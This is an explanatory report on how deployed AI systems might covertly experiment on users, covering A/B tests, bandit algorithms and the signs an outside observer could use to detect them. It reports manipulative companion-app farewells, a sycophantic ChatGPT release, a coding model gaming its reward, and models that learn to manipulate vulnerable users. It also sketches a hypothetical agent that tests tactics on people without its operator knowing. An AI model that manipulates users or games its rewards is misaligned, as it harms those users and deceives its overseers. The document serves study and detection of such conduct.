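# Detecting covert adaptive experimentation on users by deployed AI systems

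## What it means for an AI system to experiment on its users

Covert adaptive experimentation means varying how a product behaves across users or occasions, recording how users respond, and adjusting its behaviour accordingly, all without their knowledge. It is related to the more familiar A/B test, which assigns users at random to versions of a product and compares what they do. Companies have run A/B tests on websites for many years, mostly on innocuous features such as colours and page layouts. With a chatbot, they can vary far more, including its tone, its advice, how warmly it greets users, and how it reacts when they want to leave.

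Users can seldom see that a test is running. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman searched a January 2016 crawl of the top 100,000 websites for code from one testing provider, Optimizely. The code appeared on 3,306 sites and defined around 51,471 experiments. In one, the New York Times tested the headline "Turkey's Prime Minister Quits in Rift With President" against "Premier to Quit Amid Turkey's Authoritarian Turn". Reisman could count the experiments only because Optimizely put each test's full logic into a script that every visitor's browser downloads. A chatbot's operator can keep that logic on its own servers, so that users receive only the reply.

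### A companion app with two closing lines

Suppose a company runs a companion app, a chatbot that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. The app holds 2,000 conversations a day, each with a different user. When a user says goodbye, the app answers with one of two closing lines. Of the users who see line A, 40% return the next day, compared with 42% of those who see line B. The company doesn't know these percentages in advance and runs the experiment to find out which line brings back more users.

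Lines A and B are the variants, which statisticians also call arms. The assignment is the rule that decides who gets which variant. The app could choose at random at every goodbye, or it could derive the choice from the user's account number so that the same person always gets the same line, which engineers call sticky assignment. The reward is the measured response the system tries to increase, here a return visit the next day. Exploration means trying a variant to learn about it, not because it looks best. On the first morning, every closing line is exploration, since there is no evidence yet for either. A month later, when B has done better, an occasional A still counts as exploration if the app sends it to check that B really is better. Some systems split their users evenly until the test ends, while others use a bandit algorithm, which shifts traffic towards the better variant as results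 come in.

The two lines are invented, but real companion apps also send replies that seem meant to keep a departing user talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in six widely downloaded apps. In each conversation, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic. Some replies appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others to curiosity, for example by offering to show the user a selfie. In separate experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger drove the effect, not enjoyment, so the reward in the example, a return visit, does not show that the user enjoyed the conversation.

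The audit does not establish where the lines came from. A scriptwriter may have written them, the underlying model may have learned them from fiction and chat logs, or they may have been chosen because they worked in a test on users. The replies would read the same in all three cases, but only the last would be an experiment.

### The parts of the definition

An experiment on users needs variation, a measured response, and a change of behaviour that follows from the response. Suppose a company's app can send users line A or line B. If the company sends everyone line B and counts how many come back, it has measured a response but varied nothing. If it sends out both lines but never looks at the figures, it can't learn from the variation. The third condition is the most demanding because it requires that the app would have ended up with line A if more users had come back after receiving that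 line.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar test, taken from work by Kenton and co-authors, in which an agent is roughly a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions influenced the world differently. Someone who cannot see inside an app can also use this idea, by responding to the app differently and watching whether its behaviour changes in response.

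The change can apply to everyone or to one person. In pooled learning, the app learns from many users' responses and applies the result to all of them, so that after some weeks everyone hears closing line B. In single-user learning, it tries line A on one man on Monday and B on Tuesday, records that he returned only after B, and uses B with him from then on, without changing the closing line that other users hear.

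Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Experiments can also be covert to different degrees. A user may know that technology companies run tests, and may even have accepted terms that mention them, without knowing that her own goodbye is part of one or that the company records whether she returns. Asking people does not measure covertness well. Carroll and colleagues point out that subjects may be wrong about how a system works, and that being asked can prompt them to agree that something was going on.

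The definition covers experiments whether or not they cause harm. An app that tests two explanations of how to take a medicine, and keeps the one that patients follow more reliably, meets every condition if it does this without telling them. Whether an experiment is running is a separate question from whether it is wrong, though people have argued about both at once since newspapers first covered the subject.

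### The Facebook study

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see when they open the site, for 689,003 people who used it in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether moods spread between people through text alone. The paper also describes the work as one of the tests Facebook uses to develop its ranking of posts, in this case a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

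Two experiments ran in parallel. One omitted some of friends' positive posts from users' feeds, and the other omitted some of their negative posts. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Each time a user viewed the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user's ID number. Omitted posts stayed visible on the friend's own page. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so omitting a tenth of the positive posts removes more of the feed than omitting a tenth of the negative ones. Each experiment therefore had its own control group, whose members lost a matching share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four conditions posted during the week.

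People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use fewer positive words, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and their negative words rose by 0.04 points. With fewer negative posts the pattern reversed: negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Measured by Cohen's d, the gap between two groups divided by the spread among individuals, the effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. The effect on activity was easier to see. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, and a company that depends on its users' posts has good reason to care about that drop.

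In their Facebook study, Kramer and colleagues varied what users saw and measured how they responded, without the users' knowledge. They did not report that Facebook changed its ranking because of the result, so the record does not show that the experiment was adaptive.

The dispute was about consent. The researchers held that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* why neither university review nor federal rules had covered the study. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review of human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The federal policy on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, did not bind Facebook because it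 was a private company. Verma stood by the decision to publish but called it a matter of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer, who argued that the experiment was morally acceptable and that scientists should do more like it, and Recuber, who disagreed. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* summarises the "A/B illusion" described by Meyer and others, in which people object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody. Applied to the companion app, the argument is that if the company may give all its users line A or all of them line B, it is hard to see what is wrong with giving each line to half of them and comparing the results.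 This is a good argument only if both lines are unobjectionable. If line B works by making people feel guilty, the users who receive it have a complaint about the line itself, and secrecy makes it harder for them to complain. The same overview suggests getting consent beforehand, or giving an explanation afterwards, when researchers test strategies that people might consider deceptive or manipulative.

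Companies still rely heavily on terms of service to inform users about experiments. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learned how to respond to potentially abusive accounts by experimenting on a social network's users. Reviewers of the project concluded that the network's terms gave users sufficient transparency. Asking for consent could also have skewed the results, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently, and those who agree to take part may not resemble other users. This gives honest experimenters, as well as manipulative ones, a practical reason not to tell users.

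In a later case, the researchers could not appeal to a platform's terms. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that survive. For some comments, other models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, a language model picked the best, and success was measured by the forum's own marker for a changed mind. One of the three conditions used a model trained on comments that had earned this marker, although there is no sign that the accounts kept learning from their own results. The researchers themselves told the moderators about the project after it had ended, and Reddit's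 chief legal officer then called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The public had likewise learned of the Facebook study from the people who ran it, through their published paper.

### Who experiments, and who knows

In both cases, people designed the experiment and did not tell its subjects about it. With a deployed AI system there are other possibilities, which differ in how much the operator knows.

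In the familiar case, a company experiments on users to test its AI product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a candidate version of ChatGPT to a small number of users before release and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. One candidate did well in these tests in April 2025, and OpenAI launched it even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to The Decoder, which drew on New York Times reporting, a version labelled "HH" internally had become the favourite because users returned more often, which is also what the companion app is rewarded for.

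When a company runs a test on its users, the company knows about it and the users do not. The company writes or trains the variants, picks the reward and reads the results, though it can still misread them. OpenAI, for example, knew that people liked its new model but did not understand what they liked about it. Outsiders may discover a test only by luck. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) describes the confusion over a test that was meant to affect 2% of new sign-ups to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. People noticed because Anthropic had mistakenly changed its public web pages for everyone. It then restored the pages, and it seemed to Willison that the test might still be running unseen.

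A training loop can also experiment on users. In online reinforcement learning, the operator repeatedly updates a deployed model using rewards that its live users generate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe such a loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, for a coding assistant from the company Cursor. The loop can replace the model as often as every five hours. Nobody has to write variants, because a language model chooses its words partly by chance and so gives users with similar requests somewhat different answers. Each update then makes the better-rewarded kinds of answer more likely. If a companion app were trained this way, no file would list alternative goodbyes to test, but the app's goodbyes would drift towards whatever brought people back.

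The operator of a training loop knows that the loop is running and what it rewards, but has to discover what the model has learned. At one point Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward. Averages do not always reveal such a habit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what a loop can learn, but not how often this happens in a product.

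The remaining candidate is an AI agent that, without being asked, tries things on people and remembers what worked. It might keep notes between conversations, record that a user stayed longer after a personal question, and ask more personal questions. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent, which separates this case from the training loop. A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing so raised its reward in training, even if it does no planning. It has *intent*, in their modest sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. An agent that runs its own trials would show intent, whereas a training loop needs only the incentive. The operator could then be as unaware of the trials as the user, since it would have set up no test and would have no results page to check.

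The components of such an agent exist separately. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. However, the researchers had given the agents those objectives, and choosing a tactic does not amount to testing several and keeping the best. AI agents have shown competence at experiments, but openly. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), they designed studies with human participants, the first of which recruited 288 people. An ethics committee had approved the work, a person launched the study manually, and two experimenters monitored the data collection.

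In an early paper, *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues noted that experiments on platforms like Facebook were already controversial. They argued that autonomous experimentation, in which a system runs the trials itself, posed distinct risks that had not received enough attention.

### What looks like an experiment and is not

A user may compare notes with a friend and find that the companion app treats them differently. This is weak evidence that the app is experimenting on them, because four ordinary practices produce some of the same signs.

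| | Similar users get different behaviour at the same time | A user keeps the same version | Behaviour changes over time | The change depends on users' responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert adaptive experiment | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Random sampling of text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Personalisation | No, only users who differ | Yes, while their data stay the same | When their data change | Sometimes, for that user |
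| Staged roll-out | Yes, until it is complete | Usually | Yes, towards the new version | Only if problems halt it |
| Ordinary update | Only if it reaches part of the traffic | Until the update | Yes | Not directly |

The right-hand column does most to separate an experiment from the rest, and it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

Random sampling is the most common source of false alarms. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word and then draws one, so the same question can bring different answers. Operators can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely piece, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That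 order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Other people's requests can therefore change the wording of a user's reply, even though no one has chosen a variant for that user.

Personalisation gives people different outputs based on known differences between them, without randomising. An app that closes with "sleep well" for users whose clocks show midnight is personalising. Personalisation is harder to distinguish from experimentation when the app also adapts to what a person does, for instance by dropping a nickname after she complains. Trying several nicknames to see which kept her talking would be single-user learning. Companies also combine personalisation with experimentation. Reisman found a fitness company that singled out internet addresses under the label "IP addresses Spending more than $1000" and then tested whether a button shown to those users should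 read "learn more" or "buy now".

Staged roll-outs come closest to experimentation. The operator gives a new version to a growing share of users and watches for trouble. OpenAI released its April 2025 update over two days, monitored the response for two more, and then took about 24 hours to reverse it. During the release, similar users were talking to different models while the company measured their reactions. In a roll-out, the operator plans to give everyone the new version unless something breaks, whereas in an experiment users' responses determine which version is kept. An observer who saw only the first day could not tell which of the two was under way.

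Ordinary updates can be hard to recognise because they often do not reach all users at once. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, and an instruction to be brief. Each affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug, in part because two unrelated experiments were running at the time. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults had also degraded Claude's answers, and InfoQ (2025) reported that they were at first mistaken for normal variation. With one of these faults, once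 a user's request had gone to the wrong type of server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

A change can also be labeled an experiment without being one. Some of the "experiments" that Reisman found in Optimizely's code were just repairs, including one to a broken sign-in link on an empty shopping cart. The developers had used the testing tool because it was the quickest way to change the site.

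## How A/B tests and bandit algorithms learn from people

In an A/B test of the two closing lines, the companion app assigns lines at random, measures who returns and compares the groups. The company changes nothing until the test is over. With a bandit algorithm, the line a user sees depends on how earlier users responded, even while the test is still running.

### An A/B test from start to finish

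Without random assignment, the comparison can't reliably show which line works better. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft Office 365, where users who see error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more of these problems and rarely cancel. Similarly, if the companion app sent line B mainly to its most talkative users, those users would return more often whichever line they got.

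A random split solves this problem because the two groups then differ only by chance. The app can make the split by putting each account number through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that account. Users with even results get line A, and users with odd results get line B. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, recommends this kind of "sticky" assignment, in which each user keeps the same variant and one user's variant reveals nothing about another's. Experimenters often start with a small share of users on the new variant, in case it is badly broken, then move to an even split, which gives the test the most statistical power.

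The company also needs a metric that it can measure within a week or two and that predicts what it wants in the long run. The number of queries is a poor metric for a search engine, because people have to search again when the answers are worse, so Kohavi and Longbotham recommend counting repeat visits instead. The companion app's metric, whether a user returns the next day, also measures repeat visits.

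Now suppose n users get each line. A yes/no response with probability p has variance σ² = p(1 − p), which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The difference between the two groups' return rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of σ√(2/n). The null hypothesis is that both lines work equally well. By convention, the company rejects it if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the lines did work equally well, this would happen in 5% of tests, so the test's significance level is 5%.

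A test can also miss a real difference. Experimenters usually ask for 80% power, and for that the true difference, δ, has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, round up to a rule of thumb:

n = 16σ²/δ² users per arm

For the companion app, n = 16 × 0.24 / 0.02² = 9,600. The two arms together need 19,200 conversations, or about ten days of traffic. Here n is the number of users in each arm, and the example assumes that every conversation is with a different user. In a real app, many conversations would be with people who had already taken part. These add less information than conversations with new people, so the test would take longer.

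Because the formula squares δ, detecting a small effect takes many users. If line B raised returns by 0.4 percentage points instead of two, the app would need 240,000 users per arm, or eight months of traffic. Very large companies have the same problem, since they care about very small changes. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online shop with $50 billion in annual revenue that would need 9.2 billion users per arm in a single week to detect a change of 0.02%.

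Companies can reduce the number of users a test needs by using what they recorded about each user beforehand. If that earlier behaviour has a correlation of ρ with the metric, adjusting for it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the companion app would need 7,200 users per arm instead of 9,600. An outsider who opens new accounts can't make this adjustment because those accounts have no history.

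When the test ends, someone decides which line to use. If line B has won, the company can send it to everyone, although it will usually check first that nothing else, such as the rate of crashes or cancellations, has got worse.

### How often tests succeed

Most ideas that companies test in A/B tests do not produce a real improvement in the main metric. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected the success rates that companies and their staff had published. The rate was 33% at Microsoft as a whole but 15% at its search engine, Bing. It was about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search team.

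More than 300 teams at Spotify run over 10,000 experiments a year, according to *win rate*, a page about the company's testing platform. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of the experiments, roughly 12% end with a change that improves a metric and harms none. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because some other measure, such as session length or crash rate, has worsened. The company says its success rate is low partly because years of testing have already found the easy improvements.

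*Introduction and Motivation* reports that successful tests typically bring improvements of between 0.1% and 2%. An exception came in 2012, when lengthening the headlines of ads raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. A developer tried the change after a colleague's suggestion had sat on a list for more than six months. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and finds a simple change with an effect that large once every few years.

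Line B raises returns from 40% to 42%, a relative gain of 5%, which is unusually large by these standards. Chatbots may or may not offer larger gains than web pages do. These percentages measure how people respond, not how differently the company treats them. One closing line might wish the user good night and the other might accuse her of leaving a friend alone, and the return rates could still be only two points apart. An auditor who compares the lines may therefore find a large difference where the company's own metric barely changes.

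When real improvements are rare, many of the apparent ones are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 80 of them (8%) are real improvements. Tests with 80% power detect 64 of those. Of the other 920 ideas, 2.5%, or 23, look like significant improvements by chance, so 26% of the 87 apparent wins are false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* found a similar rate in 2,766 commercial experiments, where between 18% and 25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level were false, mostly because about 70% of the effects tested were truly zero. Users get the false winners along with the real ones, so a company can change how its product treats people because of random variation in the data.

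### Why stopping early misleads

These error rates assume that the company checks the result once, at the end. Suppose the two closing lines are equally good and the company runs its significance test every evening. Each test is another chance of a false positive, so over ten evenings the probability of at least one significant result is about 19%, not 5%. If the company stops at the first significant result, it will adopt a line that is no better nearly four times as often as it expects.

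Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, investigated how often experimenters do this. They had daily records of 2,101 experiments that businesses started on the Optimizely platform in April 2014. The businesses could watch a "confidence" figure change on their dashboards and end a test at any time. On any given day, chance almost entirely determines whether a test near 90% confidence shows slightly more or slightly less. If experimenters are much more likely to stop just above 90% than just below it, the figure itself must be the reason.

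Berman and colleagues found such a jump, and estimated that about 57% of experimenters whose tests came close to 90% decided when to stop based on whether they had reached that threshold. This raised the share of those experimenters' significant results that were false from 33% to 42%. The evidence for the jump is not overwhelming, as it appeared in nine of the 15 ranges around the threshold that they examined. Optimizely suspected the same problem and in 2015 introduced sequential tests, which stay valid however often experimenters check the results.

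Early stopping also exaggerates real effects. After one day, the companion app has 1,000 users per line, and the difference must exceed 4.3 points to be significant. The true difference is two points, so if line B wins significantly on the first day, its measured advantage must be more than double the true one.

Very small tests can exaggerate effects enormously. A marketing study published in 2023 reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites, each with about two million users or more, in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025). Their estimates were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none significantly different from zero.

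### Bandit algorithms and regret

While an A/B test runs, half the users get the worse line. In the ten-day test of the companion app, 9,600 users hear line A, and the company misses about 192 return visits that line B would have brought. Bandit algorithms try to reduce that loss by acting on the results before the experiment ends. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The problem is like that of a gambler who faces several arms with unknown payouts and can learn about them only by playing.

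The usual measure of an algorithm's performance is regret, which is the reward the best arm would have brought over the whole period minus the expected reward from the arms the algorithm actually used. In the example, every conversation that ends with line A adds 0.02 to the regret. Regret includes only the company's losses, not the user's.

A greedy rule, which always sends the line with the better record so far, can get stuck on one line. If the first user who hears line A returns and the first who hears line B does not, line B's return rate is zero, line A's will always be higher, and the app will never try line B again. To avoid this, an algorithm has to explore, which means sometimes sending the line with the worse record.

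Epsilon-greedy does so in the simplest way. With probability 1 − ε the app sends the line with the better record, and with probability ε it picks a line at random. If ε is 10%, half of the random picks land on the better line anyway, so 5% of users, or 100 a day, get the worse one. The company therefore loses two return visits a day for as long as the algorithm runs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes how to reduce this loss by shrinking ε over time. After t conversations with K arms, ε is K/(d²t), where d is smaller than the true gap between the best arm and the next. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of conversations. With d just under 0.02, the companion app would choose at random for about the first 5,000 conversations, and by the 50,000th it would do so one time in ten. To choose d, however, the company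 has to guess the size of the gap it hopes to measure.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms explore without randomness. They add a bonus to each arm's average that shrinks as the arm collects data, then choose the arm with the highest total. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) gives a simple version with a bonus of √(2 log(1/c)/n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has used the arm and c is a small constant. Suppose c is 0.05, and the app has sent line A 4,000 times with a 40% return rate and line B 1,000 times with a 38% return rate. Line A scores 40 + 3.9 = 43.9 points, and line B scores 38 + 7.7 = 45.7. The app sends line B, although its record is worse, because there is still a fair chance that it is better.

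Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper on clinical trials, chooses each arm as often as the evidence suggests that it is the best. For each closing line the app keeps two counts, S for the users who returned and F for those who did not. Together they define a beta distribution, Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which is a curve showing how plausible each possible return rate is. Before any data come in, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. At each goodbye, the app does the following:

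1. It draws one return rate at random from each line's distribution.
2. It sends the line with the higher draw.
3. If the user returns, it adds one to that line's S. If not, it adds one to that line's F.

As the counts grow, the curves narrow and the better line has the highest draw more often. Russo and colleagues compare this with epsilon-greedy in an example with three arms. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. In its random trials, epsilon-greedy would try the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third is still uncertain. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that Thompson sampling's expected regret over T rounds with K arms grows no faster than √(KT ln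 T), so the average loss per conversation shrinks towards zero.

### Thompson sampling on the two closing lines

Suppose at first that the app splits conversations evenly between the two lines and only tracks the probability that line B is better. The difference between the lines is 0.02, with a standard error of about √(0.48/n), where n is the number of conversations per arm. The probability reaches 95% when the difference is 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 3,250 conversations per arm.

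This is a third of the 9,600 that the A/B test needs, but most of the apparent saving comes from comparing different standards. The larger number gives an 80% chance of passing a strict test, while the smaller one assumes that users return at exactly the true rates. In practice, the probability at that point will be above 95% only about half the time, and line A will still be ahead in one run in twenty.

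With Thompson sampling, line B's share of the traffic follows this probability. The table shows a run in which users return at the true rates and the app updates its counts once a night. A user who talks on day 1 has until the end of day 2 to come back, so the first day's results cannot affect the split until day 3.

| Day | Complete results | Line B's share of traffic | Users who get line A that day |
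|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | 50% | 1,000 |
| 3 | Day 1 | 82% | 360 |
| 4 | Days 1–2 | 90% | 200 |
| 5 | Days 1–3 | 94% | 120 |
| 7 | Days 1–5 | 96% | 70 |
| 10 | Days 1–8 | 98% | 50 |

Over the ten days, Thompson sampling gives line A to about 3,000 users, compared with 10,000 under an even split, and the regret is about 60 missed return visits instead of 200. However, the evidence is weaker because Thompson sampling collects so few recent observations of line A. Once all the results are in, the probability that line B is better would be 98%, compared with 99.8% under an even split. In about 18% of runs, line A would be ahead by chance after the first day's results, and on day 3 more users would get line A than line B.

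### Choosing by context

So far the app has looked for the one line that works best for everybody. Suppose half its users are new and half have been talking to it for months. Line A brings back 40% of each group, while line B brings back 38% of the new users and 46% of the long-term users. Line B wins overall, 42% to 40%, but sending line A to the new users and line B to the others would bring back 43%. A contextual bandit can learn to do this because it predicts each arm's reward from what the operator knows about the user and the situation.

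Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026) tested a bandit algorithm on product pages at the American retailer Target in *Designing for the Next Click*. The algorithm chose and ordered seven of 18 recommendation panels, and a click on a panel counted as the reward. It predicted each panel's chance of a click as a weighted sum of 24 features, such as the product's category and relative price and whether the visitor had recently looked at something similar. It then added a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction, as UCB does. The model retrained daily on recent data.

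The test lasted almost two weeks and covered 30% of the traffic, and half of that traffic kept the existing fixed order. Click-through with the bandit was 4.9% higher on Target's website and 2.4% higher in its phone app. The algorithm explored for a few days and then moved traffic towards the panels that did well, and its estimated regret levelled off after day 3. It also adapted to context. People looking for an Apple Watch got a prominent panel of best-selling Apple products, while people looking at a discounted item got offers on similar things.

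The comparison was with an order set by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from this tailoring. A single better order for everyone might have achieved much of it. Drawing on their work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of inference in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*. When nobody can tell in advance which single message is best, an algorithm that varies its messages may do well just because it avoids relying entirely on a bad one. They recommend comparing a contextual bandit with the best fixed choice and with a bandit that ignores context.

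### What limits these methods

An algorithm can't learn from a reward until it arrives. If the reward is whether the user returns the next day, the companion app has to explore for two days without feedback, and an app that learned from one person alone would get at most one such reward a day. At Thumbtack the outcome that matters takes weeks, so Lee and colleagues train on a faster substitute. In one of their simulations, the substitute had a correlation of 0.77 with the true outcome across individual users but ranked the messages in exactly the reverse order. The algorithm that maximised it did 50% worse on the true outcome than random choice. The companion app could make the same mistake if it rewarded replies to its goodbye. Replies arrive within minutes, but a goodbye that provokes one may also drive the user away within a month.

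People also react to change itself. A new closing line may do well because it is new, or badly because users are used to the old one. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running a test for at least a week, and long enough for these effects to settle if the experimenter suspects them. Bandits are more vulnerable to these effects because they commit to an option early. In the run above, the app has sent line B about 17,000 times after ten days, with a 42% return rate. If the novelty then wore off and the rate fell to 39%, it would take another 34,000 conversations with line B, or at least 17 days, for its running average to drop to line A's 40%.

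Tastes also change for ordinary reasons. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) reports that the balance between music and podcasts on Spotify shifts with the hour and the day of the week. An operator can respond by discarding old data, including the time of day in the context, or continuing to explore indefinitely.

When the split and the users' behaviour change together, the worse option can look better in the totals. Suppose that return rates fall by ten points at weekends, to 30% for line A and 32% for line B, and that the app gives line B 10% of its traffic on weekdays and 50% at weekends. Line B does better every day, but its return rate over the week is 35.3%, compared with 38.2% for line A, because most of line B's users came at the weekend. This is Simpson's paradox, and it is why Kohavi and Longbotham want the percentages in an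 A/B test to stay fixed throughout. A bandit changes them by design, so its operator has to compare the arms within each period.

All these comparisons assume that one user's variant does not affect other users. This is nearly true of a companion app, where people talk in private, unless they post screenshots of their goodbyes. It is less true of social platforms, where experimenters sometimes give each test group its own share of both viewers and creators. That separation creates a new distortion. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a trial in which every group had the same algorithm but some had fewer creators. In the groups with fewer creators, completed views of new and little-seen stories fell by 19%.

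### The traces each method leaves

Someone outside the company sees only which users get which line and when, not the counts or averages. The methods produce different patterns in these assignments.

| Method | Traffic during learning | Traffic afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | A fixed split, often after a small start | One line for everybody, sometimes with a small comparison group |
| Epsilon-greedy | One line dominates, and the lead can change suddenly | A small, constant share for the other line, unless ε shrinks |
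| UCB | The same line for everybody at any one moment, with switches | Switches become rarer |
| Thompson sampling | A split that drifts towards one line | A share for the other line that keeps shrinking |
| Contextual bandit | Different splits for different kinds of user | Much like personalisation, plus any exploration that remains |

Sticky assignment can hide some of these patterns. If the companion app ran Thompson sampling but let each user keep the first line they got, no user would see their own goodbye change. Line B would become steadily more common only among new accounts. With UCB, if the app updated its scores once a night, everybody would get the same line on any given day, A on some days and B on others, which would look like a series of ordinary updates.

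Exploration is easy to miss when it makes up a small share of a system's decisions. Feijer and colleagues describe a system that Spotify has used on its home page since March 2025, in which 1.5% of decisions are exploratory. If each observation had a 1.5% chance of catching an exploratory decision, an outsider would need about 200 observations to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Recognising one would be harder still. Feijer and colleagues got better results by exploring close to what each user already listened to than by exploring uniformly across all mixes of music and podcasts, so an exploratory page may look much like a normal one.

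Even when an outsider finds a small group that is treated differently, the system may not be exploring. Berman and colleagues note that some experimenters keep a few visitors on the losing version after a test ends, as a lasting comparison. In the companion app, 5% of users might still get line A months later, either because the system is exploring or because the company kept a comparison group. The two cases would look different only if people's tastes changed and line A started to bring back more users. Epsilon-greedy would then eventually switch the majority to line A, whereas the comparison group would stay at 5% until someone at the company changed it.

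## What testing on users has achieved in engagement and persuasion

Line B brings back 5% more users than line A, which would be an unusually good result for a change to a web page. Several companies have published their gains from testing AI systems on their users, and some of the gains with chatbots are larger than 5%.

### How large the gains are

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company took the model behind these characters through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each of those eight came out of the same loop:

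1. Meta logs users' conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and keeps a varied sample.
2. Annotators read a conversation with two possible next replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. Their choices train a reward model, which scores any reply for how engaging it is likely to be.
4. Candidate models write several replies to real users' messages, and the best-scoring replies become training examples for the next version. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely.
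5. Meta gives the new version to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, while another 10% keeps the current version. After seven days it compares the two groups.

Meta needs the reward model because nobody can calculate how a change to one reply would alter a user's engagement over a week. The model gives each reply a score r, and training fits the scores to the annotators' choices with this formula:

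P(annotators prefer reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators are equally likely to choose either one. If reply 1 scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose reply 1 73% of the time.

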